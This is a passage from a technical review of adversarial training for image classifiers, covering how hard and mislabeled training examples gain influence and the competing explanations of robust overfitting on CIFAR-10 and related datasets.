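Adversarial training gives every example the same weight, $1/n$, and the same perturbation budget, $r$. Its adversary can't shift weight onto a mislabeled example, as an f-divergence adversary can, or use one example's budget to perturb another, as a Wasserstein adversary can. But it does raise each example's loss, and usually the size of its gradient. These increases vary across examples, so some examples can still gain influence on training.

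### Equal weights, unequal gradients

A linear classifier with the logistic loss shows which examples gain influence under adversarial training. The worst perturbation of size $r$ moves the input directly away from the side that matches its recorded label. If the weight vector has length 1, this lowers the margin from $m$ to $m-r$. At margin $m$, the example's influence on the model's output is the size of the loss's slope, $1/(1+e^{m})$, which never exceeds 1. With $r=1$, three typical examples change as follows.

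| Example | Margin | Loss before | Loss after | Pull before | Pull after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| Near the boundary | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Mislabeled | −5 | 5.01 | 6.00 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The mislabeled example's loss rises the most, by almost one unit, but its pull hardly changes because it was already close to the limit. The example near the boundary gains the most pull. The easy example's pull more than doubles but is still tiny.

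In the 100-example case, with logistic losses and a weight vector of length 1, adversarial training with a budget of 1 lowers the mislabeled examples' share of the total pull from 13 to 7 percent, because the pull of the 90 easy examples grows more. The minority's share also falls, from 32 to 23 percent. By contrast, KL reweighting at temperature 1 raised the mislabeled share to 93 percent.

Unlike a linear model, a deep network can be much steeper in some places than in others. Suppose a network has memorised a wrong label and now has a margin of 3 on it. The example's pull is down to 0.05, so it has little further effect under ERM, which evaluates the loss only at the example itself. But if the network predicts the correct class a short distance away, its output must change quickly in between. A perturbation might lower the margin by 8, to −5, which would raise the pull to 0.99. Under adversarial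 training, a mislabeled example therefore keeps its influence until the network predicts the wrong label throughout the ball of radius $r$.

### Perturbation widens the gap between hard and easy

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove a general version of the comparison between the first two rows. They take two examples with the same label, a hard one at distance $d_1$ from the boundary and an easy one at a larger distance $d_2$, and compare the lengths of their gradients. They assume that the weight vector has length 1 and that all inputs have nearly the same length, perturbed or not, so that the gradients differ in length only through the factor $1/(1+e^{d})$. If the model classifies the hard example correctly and $0<r<(d_1+d_2)/2$, then

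$$\frac{1}{1+e^{d_1-r}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{d_2-r}}\;>\;\frac{1}{1+e^{d_1}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{d_2}}.$$

The factor changes fastest at the boundary, and at the same rate at equal distances on either side. The gap therefore widens as long as the perturbed hard example is closer to the boundary than the perturbed easy one, which holds until $r$ reaches $(d_1+d_2)/2$. For distances of 0.5 and 5, the gap grows from 0.37 at $r=0$ to 0.60 at $r=1$ and peaks at 0.81 at $r=2.75$.

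The theorem doesn't cover examples on the wrong side of the boundary, where mislabeled ones usually start, but the same calculation works with a negative $d_1$. At $r=1$, the gap between a mislabeled example at −1 and an easy one at 5 grows from 0.72 to 0.86. If the mislabeled example is at −5 instead, the gap shrinks slightly, from 0.987 to 0.980. So perturbation amplifies a mislabeled example if it is near the boundary, but not if it is far on the wrong side.

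The theorem also compares gradients under one fixed model, but in practice each budget produces a different model. Lee and colleagues therefore trained networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255. They ranked the 50,000 training images by how often a model got them wrong during training, and took the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. They averaged each group's error norm, the distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with a 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere. Earlier work had found that this norm approximates the size of an example's gradient. Late in training, the easy images had small norms that differed little between budgets, while the norms of the hard images rose markedly as the budget grew. In the network trained with a budget of 8, perturbing the images also raised the norm more for hard images than for easy ones.

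Most of these hard images must have correct labels. When Lee and colleagues trained a network on only the 10,000 hardest images, without perturbations, it reached 77.6 percent accuracy, almost the same as the 78.5 percent from training on the 10,000 easiest. A network trained on mostly wrong labels could not have reached that accuracy. Adversarial training on the same two subsets gave very different results.

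| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

When the 5,000 hardest images were included in the training set, adversarial training reached up to 100 percent robust accuracy on them. Robust accuracy on the same images fell to about zero when they were left out, below the 10 percent that guessing would give, although the network still did well on easy images left out of training. The hard images evidently contain patterns that are good enough for ordinary classification but don't survive a perturbation, though a network can still fit these images by memorising them one at a time.

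The size of the network also affects which images are hard. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each of four designs on CIFAR-10, using six variants of adversarial training and ten random seeds. They stopped each network at its best robust accuracy and counted the training images that all 60 networks of a design got wrong. The count was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for the medium-sized ResNet-18, and 1,559 for the largest design, WRN-34-10. Lee and Chung conclude that the cause is limited capacity, not corrupted data. That is surely right for most of the images, since MobileNet-V2's failures make up almost 18 percent of the training set and that many images can't be mislabeled. But larger networks are also better at memorising wrong labels, so the falling count doesn't rule out label errors among the images that only small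 networks fail on.

### Fitting a wrong label over a whole ball

Networks can often fit noisy labels with little loss of ordinary test accuracy, which is called benign overfitting. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) studied how memorising a wrong label affects predictions on nearby inputs, and proved that benign overfitting can still make a network easy to attack.

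Suppose that $N$ balls of radius $r/2$ together contain a share $c_1$ of the data, that each ball contains a share of at least $c_2/N$, and that all inputs within a ball have the same true class. Someone then flips each training label with probability $\epsilon$. If the number of training examples satisfies

$$n\ge\frac{N}{\epsilon\,c_2}\log\frac{N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least $c_1$ at budget $r$.

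The proof is a matter of counting. A given ball receives no mislabeled example with probability at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon c_2}{N}\Big)^n\le e^{-n\epsilon c_2/N}\le\frac{\delta}{N},$$

so with probability $1-\delta$ every ball contains at least one. Two points in the same ball are at most $r$ apart. An attacker can therefore move any test input in the ball onto a mislabeled training input, where the classifier predicts the wrong class. With 100 equally common balls that cover all the data, 1 percent of labels flipped and $\delta=0.05$, about 76,000 training examples are enough to make every test input vulnerable. The classifier may still have no ordinary test errors at all, if it is wrong only at the mislabeled points themselves.

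To test this, Sanyal and colleagues picked one picture of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST and made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels. They flipped some of the labels and trained a small network with ordinary training. When the pixel noise was weak, the network couldn't memorize the mislabeled copies because they were too similar to the others, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, the network fitted every label, and adversarial error rose much more than test error. At the highest noise level, adversarial error jumped over a range of flip rates where test error stayed near zero. Most successful attacks were close to mislabeled training points in the network's internal representation, as the proof would suggest. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error again rose much faster than test error as the share of random labels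 increased.

The theorem doesn't explain results on real images very well, because nobody knows whether the required balls exist. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) removes the assumptions about them. Given enough examples, its version guarantees an adversarial error of at least a quarter of the share of the data that lies in any bounded region of inputs. The number of examples required grows with the number of balls of radius $r/2$ needed to cover the region. For MNIST with a budget of 0.2, the required number has hundreds of digits, whereas the effect already appears with 50,000 images. Paleka and Sanyal also show that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions. On a high-dimensional sphere, some classifiers fit exponentially many noisy labels and remain robust almost everywhere. The vulnerability of real networks must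 then come largely from how they generalise around a wrong label. In their experiments, mistakes by human labelers harmed robustness less than the same rate of random flips.

These results concern classifiers that are wrong at the mislabeled point and perhaps nowhere else. To fit a wrong label under adversarial training, a network must predict that label throughout a ball of radius $r$ around the point. The network then misclassifies every test input in that ball even without an attack, and an attacker with budget $r$ can move any input within $2r$ of the point into the ball.

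Correctly labeled neighbours can prevent a network from fitting a mislabeled example. If two examples with different labels are less than $2r$ apart, their balls overlap, and no classifier can match both labels at the points they share. Suppose there are two classes, and the balls of nine correctly labeled examples and one mislabeled example share a point. The total cross-entropy at that point is lowest when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, which leaves the mislabeled example with a loss of at least 2.3. However, images from different classes usually lie much further apart than $2r$, and a flexible enough network can then fit every ball.

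### Training on deliberately wrong labels

*Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with 20 or 40 percent of the labels randomly flipped. With ordinary training, the network learned the correct labels first, but after epoch 60 it quickly learned the wrong ones too, and by epoch 100 it fitted both equally well. With adversarial training, the network still fitted the correct labels much better than the wrong ones at epoch 100. Its predictions around the mislabeled images were also less certain. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the perturbed copies of correct examples, which outnumber the wrong ones and smooth out the small regions of wrong predictions that a network would otherwise form around mislabeled images.

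The benefit carried over to new images. With ordinary training, test accuracy rose and then fell as the network memorised the noisy labels, while adversarial training greatly reduced or eliminated the fall. On MNIST, adversarial training did about as well with noisy labels as with clean ones, but on CIFAR-10 the noise still lowered accuracy somewhat. These accuracies were all measured on unperturbed images, so they don't show how the noise affected robust accuracy.

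Adversarial training can keep a network from fitting some wrong labels while it still fits most of them. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15 percent of the 60,000 MNIST training images. After adversarial training, the network disagreed with the given labels on 997 images, and 994 of those labels were random. Disagreement was therefore an extremely precise way to detect suspicious labels, but it missed most of the wrong ones. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 8,100 labels were wrong, and the network had fitted roughly seven out of eight of them. Sanyal and colleagues also report that adversarially trained networks fitted none of the naturally occurring label errors that they show from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They had looked for these errors among the images that such networks got wrong, so the examples can't show how many other errors the networks fitted.

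Adversarial training's resistance to fitting wrong labels depends partly on the algorithm. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced all CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. Standard adversarial training failed to converge. TRADES, a variant that combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under perturbation, fitted nearly 100 percent of the random labels, even on perturbed images. Lack of network capacity therefore doesn't explain why the standard method failed.

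Dong, Xu and colleagues trace the failure to unstable gradients. A small change in the parameters can make the worst perturbation jump to a different part of the ball. If the gradient of the clean loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the input, then changing the parameters can alter the adversarial gradient by up to $2rK$ more than it alters the clean one. This is only an upper limit, but when they measured the gradients of standard adversarial training, they found abrupt changes. When they began with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the adversarial one, training on random labels succeeded. With partly random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the noise rate, until training stopped converging.

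Adversarial training can also help find wrong labels. The usual attack during training is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps that increase the loss and returns to the ball of allowed perturbations whenever a step leaves it. Zhu and colleagues counted how many steps PGD needed before the prediction no longer matched the recorded label. Mislabeled images needed few steps or none. The count separated wrong from right labels better than the loss did, especially when 40 percent of the labels were switched to a neighbouring class and the loss distributions for wrong and right labels overlapped. They also used the count together with the loss to pick out and relabel suspicious images during training. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the resulting network classified attacked images more accurately than one trained adversarially on the uncorrected labels.

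But the count is also low for unusual images with correct labels, such as a deer against a confusing background or an oddly shaped 8. The training examples that adversarial training fails to fit are a similar mix. Sanyal and colleagues found that accuracy on unperturbed training images fell from 99.98 percent with ordinary training to 97.2 and 86.0 percent as the perturbation budget increased, while test accuracy fell from 95.3 to 92.8 and 81.6 percent. On CIFAR-10, the training images that the adversarially trained network missed tended to be ones that a network gets right only if it has trained on them, which is true of both mislabeled and rare examples. Some closely resembled test images that the ordinary network classified correctly and the robust one didn't. In a synthetic dataset of coloured circles, adversarial training kept a wide margin around the large circles and ignored the small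 ones. In this respect it resembles trimming more than DRO, and like trimming, it does worse on minorities.

Lee and colleagues tested whether wrong labels do more damage than hard examples with correct labels. They randomised the labels of 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a tenth of the total, before adversarial training. Robust accuracy declined steadily during training when they randomised the easiest images. When they randomised the hardest, it was about the same as with the original labels, although clean accuracy fell. This suggests that correcting the labels of very hard images would do little for robustness. It doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless, because the hard images may already do harm with their original labels, and removing some of them raised robust accuracy.

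### When the perturbation changes the right label

Adversarial training moves an input from $x$ to $x'$ and keeps the label, which may not fit the perturbed image even if every label in the original dataset is correct. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that this creates label noise. Suppose many copies of an image have the true label A, and that after the perturbation A is right with probability 0.9. If every copy keeps label A, about 10 percent of the labels are wrong.

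The derivation starts with an ideal adversary that knows the true probability $p(x)$ of the recorded label and moves the input a distance $r$ in the direction that decreases $p$ fastest.

1. If the curvature of $p$ is at most $\sigma_M$, the move lowers $p$ by at least $r\|\nabla p(x)\|-\tfrac12 r^2\sigma_M$.
2. Let $x^*$ be the nearest input whose label is certain, so $p(x^*)=1$. This is a maximum, so the gradient there is zero. If the curvature is at least $\sigma_m$ in every direction, then $\|\nabla p(x)\|\ge\sigma_m\|x-x^*\|$.
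3. If $p$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then $x^*$ is at least $(1-p(x))/L$ away.
4. The recorded labels still follow the old distribution, and the share of wrong labels is at least the total variation distance between the old distribution and the new one. That distance is at least half the fall in $p$.

Averaging over $n$ examples gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{noise rate}\;\ge\;\frac{r}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{r^2}{4}\,\sigma_M-\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

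where $q$ is the average probability of the recorded label before the perturbation, which Dong, Liu and Shang call data quality.

They conclude that the noise grows in proportion to the budget, and they use this to explain why robust overfitting fades with small budgets or high-quality data. The bound supports a weaker conclusion, because it does not guarantee any noise at $q=1$, when every original label is certain. It therefore covers only data that were already somewhat ambiguous. Its second term grows with $r^2$, which makes the bound negative once $r$ exceeds $2(1-q)\sigma_m/(L\sigma_M)$. The lemma also requires positive curvature, but a probability curves downwards around its maximum, so step 2 makes sense only if $\sigma_m$ measures the size of the curvature, regardless of sign.

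A real adversary has no access to the true probabilities, so it uses the network's predictions instead. Dong, Liu and Shang prove that an adversarially trained network approximates the true probabilities, but the guarantee depends on many training inputs lying close together. If each image needs its own ball, then with ten classes and $\delta=0.05$ the bound on the approximation error is above 4, which is uninformative because total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

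Their experiments are more persuasive. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network and a budget of 16 brightness levels, and then ran ordinary training on those fixed images. Test error fell and then clearly rose, as it often does with noisy labels. It didn't rise when they trained on the original images, or on images with random pixel noise of up to 80 levels, which they chose to give a similar test error. Something specific to adversarial perturbations must cause the overfitting.

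A person would probably still give most of the perturbed images their original labels, so these labels are not wrong in the usual sense. But the perturbation adds patterns that networks associate with other classes. A network that relies on such patterns has to memorise these images as exceptions, much as it would memorise mislabeled images.

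## Do such examples cause robust overfitting?

In ordinary training, people often train a large network for as long as possible, because its test error rarely rises even after it has fitted every training example. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that longer adversarial training can increase the error on attacked test images. Rice and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the network misclassified 43.2 percent of attacked test images. With further training, it made fewer errors on attacked training images, but its error on attacked test images rose to 51.4 percent. They named this robust overfitting and also found it on three other image datasets.

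| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Robust overfitting doesn't show up in clean accuracy. Dong, Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. Robust test accuracy fell from a peak of 52.6 percent to 44.9 percent at the end of training, while accuracy on unperturbed test images rose from 83.8 to 84.8 percent. Lee and Chung looked at the test images that a network classified correctly under attack at its peak but not at the end of training. The network still recognised them without an attack, but it had become much more sensitive to perturbations of them.

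The simplest remedy is early stopping, which uses the network from the epoch when it did best on held-out data. With 1,000 held-out images and a smaller network, Rice and colleagues got a robust test error of 46.9 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for the best epoch in hindsight. None of the other standard remedies they tried had a lower error at the end of training. For example, hiding random patches of the images gave 48.8 percent, and a penalty on large parameters gave 55.2 percent. With early stopping, plain adversarial training had an error of 42.3 percent, slightly better than the 43.4 percent published for TRADES, so much of the apparent progress since the original method had come from picking a good epoch.

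Early stopping works because the harm comes late in training. This doesn't explain what the network learns in those late epochs, but many researchers suspect that fitting the hard examples causes the harm.

### Training without the hard examples

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, scored each training image by the share of epochs in which a network classified it correctly under attack, and called low-scoring images low-quality. They split CIFAR-10 into a higher-quality and a lower-quality half, dividing each class equally between them. Adversarial training on the higher-quality half gave good robust accuracy and almost no robust overfitting, in sharp contrast to training on the lower-quality half. With ordinary training, though, the lower-quality half gave higher test accuracy.

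Halving a dataset usually makes overfitting worse. To separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity, Dong, Liu and Shang trained new networks after removing more and more images, either at random or starting with the lowest quality. Robust overfitting disappeared once they had removed about 30 percent of the images by quality, or about 50 percent when training with TRADES, but it generally persisted when they removed the same number at random. Removing up to 40 percent by quality lowered peak robust accuracy by less than one point, so the later decline didn't disappear merely because the peak was lower.

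This is good evidence of causation, because the researchers changed the data and controlled for the amount. But the quality score covers the whole training run, so an image scores low if the network fits it late or never. Removing such images leaves little for the network to fit in the late epochs. The experiment therefore shows that late-fitted images contribute to robust overfitting, whatever makes the network fit them late. Random removal also doesn't control for variety, which matters because the easiest images tend to look alike.

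Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, obtained similar results with a different difficulty score, each image's average loss under attack over all epochs. They trained networks on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, again with balanced classes. Robust test error rose late in training on the random images but not on the easiest ones. On the hardest images, adversarial training failed and the overfitting was more severe. When they started with the easiest images and gradually added harder ones, the additions improved robustness only with early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the hard images too closely.

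The timing fits this account. Liu, Huang and colleagues also trained on the whole dataset and tracked the loss on groups of increasing difficulty. The loss on the easiest group fell fastest at first. Later, the losses on the harder groups fell fastest while robust test error rose. When Lee and colleagues reduced the learning rate at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall rapidly, while accuracy on the 10,000 easiest stayed the same. On its own, this is only a correlation, because a lower learning rate affects everything the network learns afterwards.

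Lee and colleagues therefore also removed images. They trained networks for 100 epochs, then continued training on either all the data, all but the 10,000 easiest images, or all but the 10,000 hardest.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Both removals shrink the dataset equally, so sample size can't explain the 3.65-point difference in robust accuracy between them. The table is weaker evidence about robust overfitting itself. The baseline of 51.80 percent is close to the peak that Dong, Xu and colleagues found and well above their final accuracy, so these figures probably come from the best epoch of each run. If so, they show that hard images lower the peak, which is a different effect from the later decline. Robust accuracy improved until Lee and colleagues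 had removed about 20 percent of the images, then worsened, and the gain was smaller at smaller budgets.

### Why fitting a hard example might reduce robustness

A simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose two inputs with different labels are a distance $D$ apart, and the network's output must be at least $+1$ throughout a ball of radius $r$ around the first and at most $-1$ throughout a ball of radius $r$ around the second. The nearest points of the two balls are $D-2r$ apart, so somewhere between them the output must have a slope of at least

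$$\frac{2}{D-2r}.$$

When the inputs are $D=10$ apart and the budget is $r=1$, this is 0.25. It rises to 1 if the budget grows to 4, or if the inputs are only 4 apart. A steep output is easier to attack because a small change in the input can change the output a lot.

Liu, Huang and colleagues prove a related result for general networks. If a network fits the perturbed training examples well, its Lipschitz constant (the most its output can change per unit of change in the input) has a lower bound that increases with the difficulty of the examples and the budget. They also study logistic regression on separable data, where the solution depends only on the examples closest to the decision boundary. If the data come from several clusters at different distances from the boundary, training on the harder clusters gives lower robust test accuracy, and the difference grows with the budget.

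Lee and colleagues' theory is less convincing. In their model, ordinary examples have one strong feature that an attacker can't reverse and many weak ones that an attacker can. Hard examples lack the strong feature and instead have a "memorization feature", which predicts the label well during training but only weakly on new data. Adversarial training on $m$ ordinary and $n$ hard examples weights the strong feature and the memorization feature in the ratio $m:n$. Lee and colleagues conclude that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy on both kinds of example.

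For ordinary examples, however, the memorization feature is zero, so the classifier's output is just

$$w_0x_0+b,$$

where $x_0$ is the strong feature, $w_0$ its weight and $b$ a constant. If $b=0$, making $w_0$ smaller doesn't change the sign of the output, so accuracy stays the same. The predicted decline requires a non-zero $b$, but the two classes in the model are mirror images of each other, which gives no reason for one. The model also assumes from the start that hard examples have no robust feature.

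### Hard or mislabeled?

Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that an image's difficulty is a property of the data rather than of a particular network. They trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85, so the two networks ranked about 92 percent of image pairs in the same order. Two networks with different designs gave a similar result. However, unusual images with correct labels would also be hard for both networks, so this similarity doesn't show that the hard images are mislabeled.

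Most of the images whose removal eliminates robust overfitting can't be mislabeled. Liu, Huang and colleagues found some ambiguous and some wrongly labeled images among the hardest, but they had to remove about 30 percent of CIFAR-10, or 15,000 images, to eliminate robust overfitting. *Data Quality Matters* notes that benchmark datasets contain only a marginal share of wrong labels, and concludes after inspecting the images that low-quality data "is not simply label noise". This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that randomising the labels of the 5,000 hardest images hardly changed robust accuracy. If mislabeled images were the main cause, making most of those 5,000 labels wrong should have noticeably lowered robust accuracy.

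The researchers who blame label noise mostly mean that the original label fits the perturbed image poorly, not that it was wrong for the clean one. Dong, Xu and colleagues object to one-hot labels, which give the recorded class a probability of 1 and all others 0, but they explicitly don't claim that the original labels are wrong. A one-hot label may be right for a clean image but give the recorded class too high a probability for a perturbed version near the decision boundary. The implicit label noise in Dong, Liu and Shang's later paper is similar, since it comes from keeping the original label after the perturbation.

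### Smaller budgets and longer training

Dong, Xu and colleagues point out that robust overfitting doesn't occur at small budgets, where one-hot labels remain more appropriate. Changing the budget is an intervention, but it changes several things at once. A larger budget makes the original labels less appropriate, raises the loss on hard images, and forces the network to separate larger balls, so nearly every explanation of robust overfitting predicts this pattern.

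The other evidence for label noise comes from very long training runs. When an ordinary training set contains many wrong labels, a network's test error may fall, rise and then fall again as training continues, a pattern known as epoch-wise double descent. Rice and colleagues had found a different kind of double descent in adversarial training, where robust test error followed this pattern as the network got wider. At every width, the final error was still much higher than the best error, so they considered robust overfitting separate from double descent.

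*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* disputes this, using much longer runs with a constant learning rate. For a large network, robust test error fell, rose, and began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. For a medium-sized network it only fell and rose, and for a small one it fell throughout. Networks trained in the ordinary way on noisy labels behave similarly. On this view, Rice and colleagues saw only the early part of a double descent.

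The resemblance supports the label-noise account but doesn't prove it, because different causes can produce curves of the same shape. The result for the small network also fits the hard-example explanation, since a small network may be unable to fit hard examples at all. Dong, Liu and Shang provide more direct evidence. They found that ordinary training overfits to a fixed set of adversarially perturbed images, so the perturbations can cause overfitting even when the attack doesn't change during training.

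### The case against small losses

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They trained networks with budgets from 0 to 10 brightness levels and compared the losses on the training data. At small budgets, most losses were small and there was no robust overfitting. At large budgets, many losses were large and many others were small. The small losses might be the anomaly, because a strong attack is supposed to produce large ones. But the large losses could also be the problem, because they distinguished the runs that overfitted from those that didn't.

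Yu and colleagues tested both possibilities on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. They first removed examples with large losses at about epoch 100, just before the decline begins, but robust accuracy still fell. They then removed examples with small losses from the start of training, and the decline disappeared. They found the same on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 with a larger network.

Yu and colleagues also divided the small-loss examples by whether their losses became small before or after the learning rate fell at epoch 100. The later group caused most of the robust overfitting. They suggest that as the network becomes more robust, attacks on some examples become too weak to be useful, and that training on these examples then does harm.

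These are interventions too, so we can't prefer the experiments on hard examples just because those experiments change the data. But a small loss at one moment doesn't mean that an example is easy. Suppose one image has a loss of 0.2 throughout 200 epochs, while another has a loss of 3 for the first 100 epochs and 0.2 for the last 100. At epoch 150, both count as small-loss examples. But the second image's average loss over the whole run is 1.6, eight times that of the first, so Liu, Huang and colleagues would rank it as much harder.

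The second image's loss became small only after epoch 100, which also makes it the kind that Yu and colleagues found most harmful. Both sides may therefore be blaming many of the same images, one because they were hard for the network for a long time and the other because the network eventually fitted them. Checking this would require the average difficulty of the images that Yu and colleagues identified.

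### Why the removal experiments disagree

The studies differ in how they measure difficulty and when they remove examples. To save computing time, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, removed part of CIFAR-10 once, at the third epoch, according to the loss under a fast single-step attack. Removing the examples with the highest losses gave slightly lower robust accuracy than removing the same number at random, and removing those with the lowest losses reduced it far more.

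| Study | Measure of difficulty | Time of removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Quality Matters* | Share of epochs with a correct prediction under attack | Before training | No decline after removing the lowest 30% |
| Liu, Huang and colleagues | Average loss under attack over all epochs | Before training | No decline with only the 10,000 easiest |
| Lee and colleagues | Errors over the whole run | After epoch 100 | Higher robust accuracy without the 10,000 hardest |
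| Yu and colleagues | Current loss under attack, large losses removed | About epoch 100 | Decline remains |
| Yu and colleagues | Current loss under attack, small losses removed | From the start | No decline |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Loss under attack at epoch 3, large losses removed | Epoch 3 | Slightly worse than random removal |

Kaufmann and colleagues didn't measure robust overfitting, so their result is little evidence about it. At the third epoch, a network hasn't learned much of the dataset, so a high loss doesn't reliably predict that an example will stay hard. But the result does show that a single early loss can't replace a score from a full training run.

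The one-time removal at epoch 100 is harder to reconcile with the other experiments. The discrepancy may arise partly because the removal left examples with intermediate losses in the training set, which the network could still fit after the learning rate fell. A loss from a single epoch is also a noisier measure than an average over many. Lee and colleagues removed examples at about the same time, using a score from the whole run, and robust accuracy improved. That doesn't directly contradict Yu and colleagues, because accuracy can improve while some decline remains.

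Removing small-loss examples also affects hard ones. Yu and colleagues describe this removal as a special case of their training method, in which an example contributes nothing to an update while its loss is below a threshold. At a threshold of 1.5, an image drops out whenever the network gives its label a probability above 22 percent under attack, and it can return if its loss rises again. In effect, this is early stopping for each image separately, and it keeps the network from closely fitting either hard or easy images. The experiment supports the view that fitting examples too closely causes robust overfitting, but it doesn't show that easy examples cause it.

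Dong, Xu and colleagues tested the reverse approach by adapting Co-teaching, which trains two networks together and has each select low-loss examples for the other. This repeatedly filters out high-loss examples. Without filtering, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, fell from 47.7 percent at the best epoch to 41.8 percent at the end. With Co-teaching, it fell only from 49.6 to 48.5 percent. If training on small-loss examples were enough to cause robust overfitting, Co-teaching should have made it worse. Co-teaching also adds a second network, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, but it suggests that repeatedly filtering out high-loss examples can reduce robust overfitting, even though removing them once did not.

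The interventions suggest that hard examples help cause robust overfitting, provided that training continues long enough for the network to fit them. An example's loss at a single point in training is a poor predictor of whether it will contribute to the overfitting.

Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, addressed the dispute by combining a remedy from each side. The one from Dong, Xu and colleagues discourages overconfident predictions, and the one from Yu and colleagues perturbs the network's parameters to raise small losses. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

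| Training | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Discouraging overconfidence | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| Raising small losses | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| Both | 50.7% | 50.5% |

Combining the two remedies was barely better than raising small losses alone. We would expect this if both addressed the same cause, but it's weak evidence, because raising small losses had already eliminated nearly all of the decline. On SVHN, the penalty on overconfidence didn't prevent robust overfitting at all. Hameed and Buesser explain that the network fitted the training data very early, before the penalty took effect. That fits the idea that close fitting causes robust overfitting no matter when in training it happens.

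### Random label flips that reduce overfitting

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NoiLIn*, found that deliberately adding wrong labels can reduce robust overfitting, although it should make it worse if the overfitting comes from memorising unsuitable labels. Their method randomly flips some of the training labels at the start of each epoch and restores them before the next. It starts by flipping 5 percent of labels and raises the share by a tenth of its current value whenever robust accuracy on held-out data declines, up to a maximum of 60 percent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.1 percent at the best epoch to 43.3 percent at the last without NoiLIn, and from 48.7 to 47.9 percent with it.

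These flips differ from ordinary label errors because they keep changing. A network can memorise a wrong label that stays the same in every epoch, but not one that the method redraws each time. Suppose each label has a 30 percent chance of being flipped to one of the nine other classes. An image's recorded class then appears 70 percent of the time and every other class 3.3 percent of the time. Even the best fixed prediction has an average loss of

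$$-0.7\log0.7-0.3\log(0.3/9)\approx1.27.$$

The flips therefore stop the average loss from approaching zero, much as removing small-loss examples does. Fixed wrong labels could still be harmful even though NoiLIn works, and its success supports the idea that memorising a particular label contributes to robust overfitting.

However, the average label can't be the whole explanation. Label smoothing replaces each one-hot label with fixed probabilities, such as 70 percent for the recorded class and 3.3 percent for each of the others, which gives the same average without randomness. Zhang and colleagues tried a version with the same schedule as NoiLIn, and accuracy still fell from 48.7 to 45.2 percent. This version reduced the decline from 4.8 to 3.5 points, although they say that label smoothing has no effect on robust overfitting. Random flips reduced the decline to 0.8 points. They suggest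 that the changing labels make the training data more varied, but acknowledge that they can't fully explain the benefit.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on which step uses them. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels only while generating the attack, and trained on the correct ones, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. An attack that raises the loss for the wrong class can push an image further into its correct class, so the result resembles a clean image more than an attacked one. Flipping labels only in the training step reduced robust overfitting, which suggests that the benefit comes from what the network learns to predict rather than from a change in the perturbations.

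### What the network learns late in training

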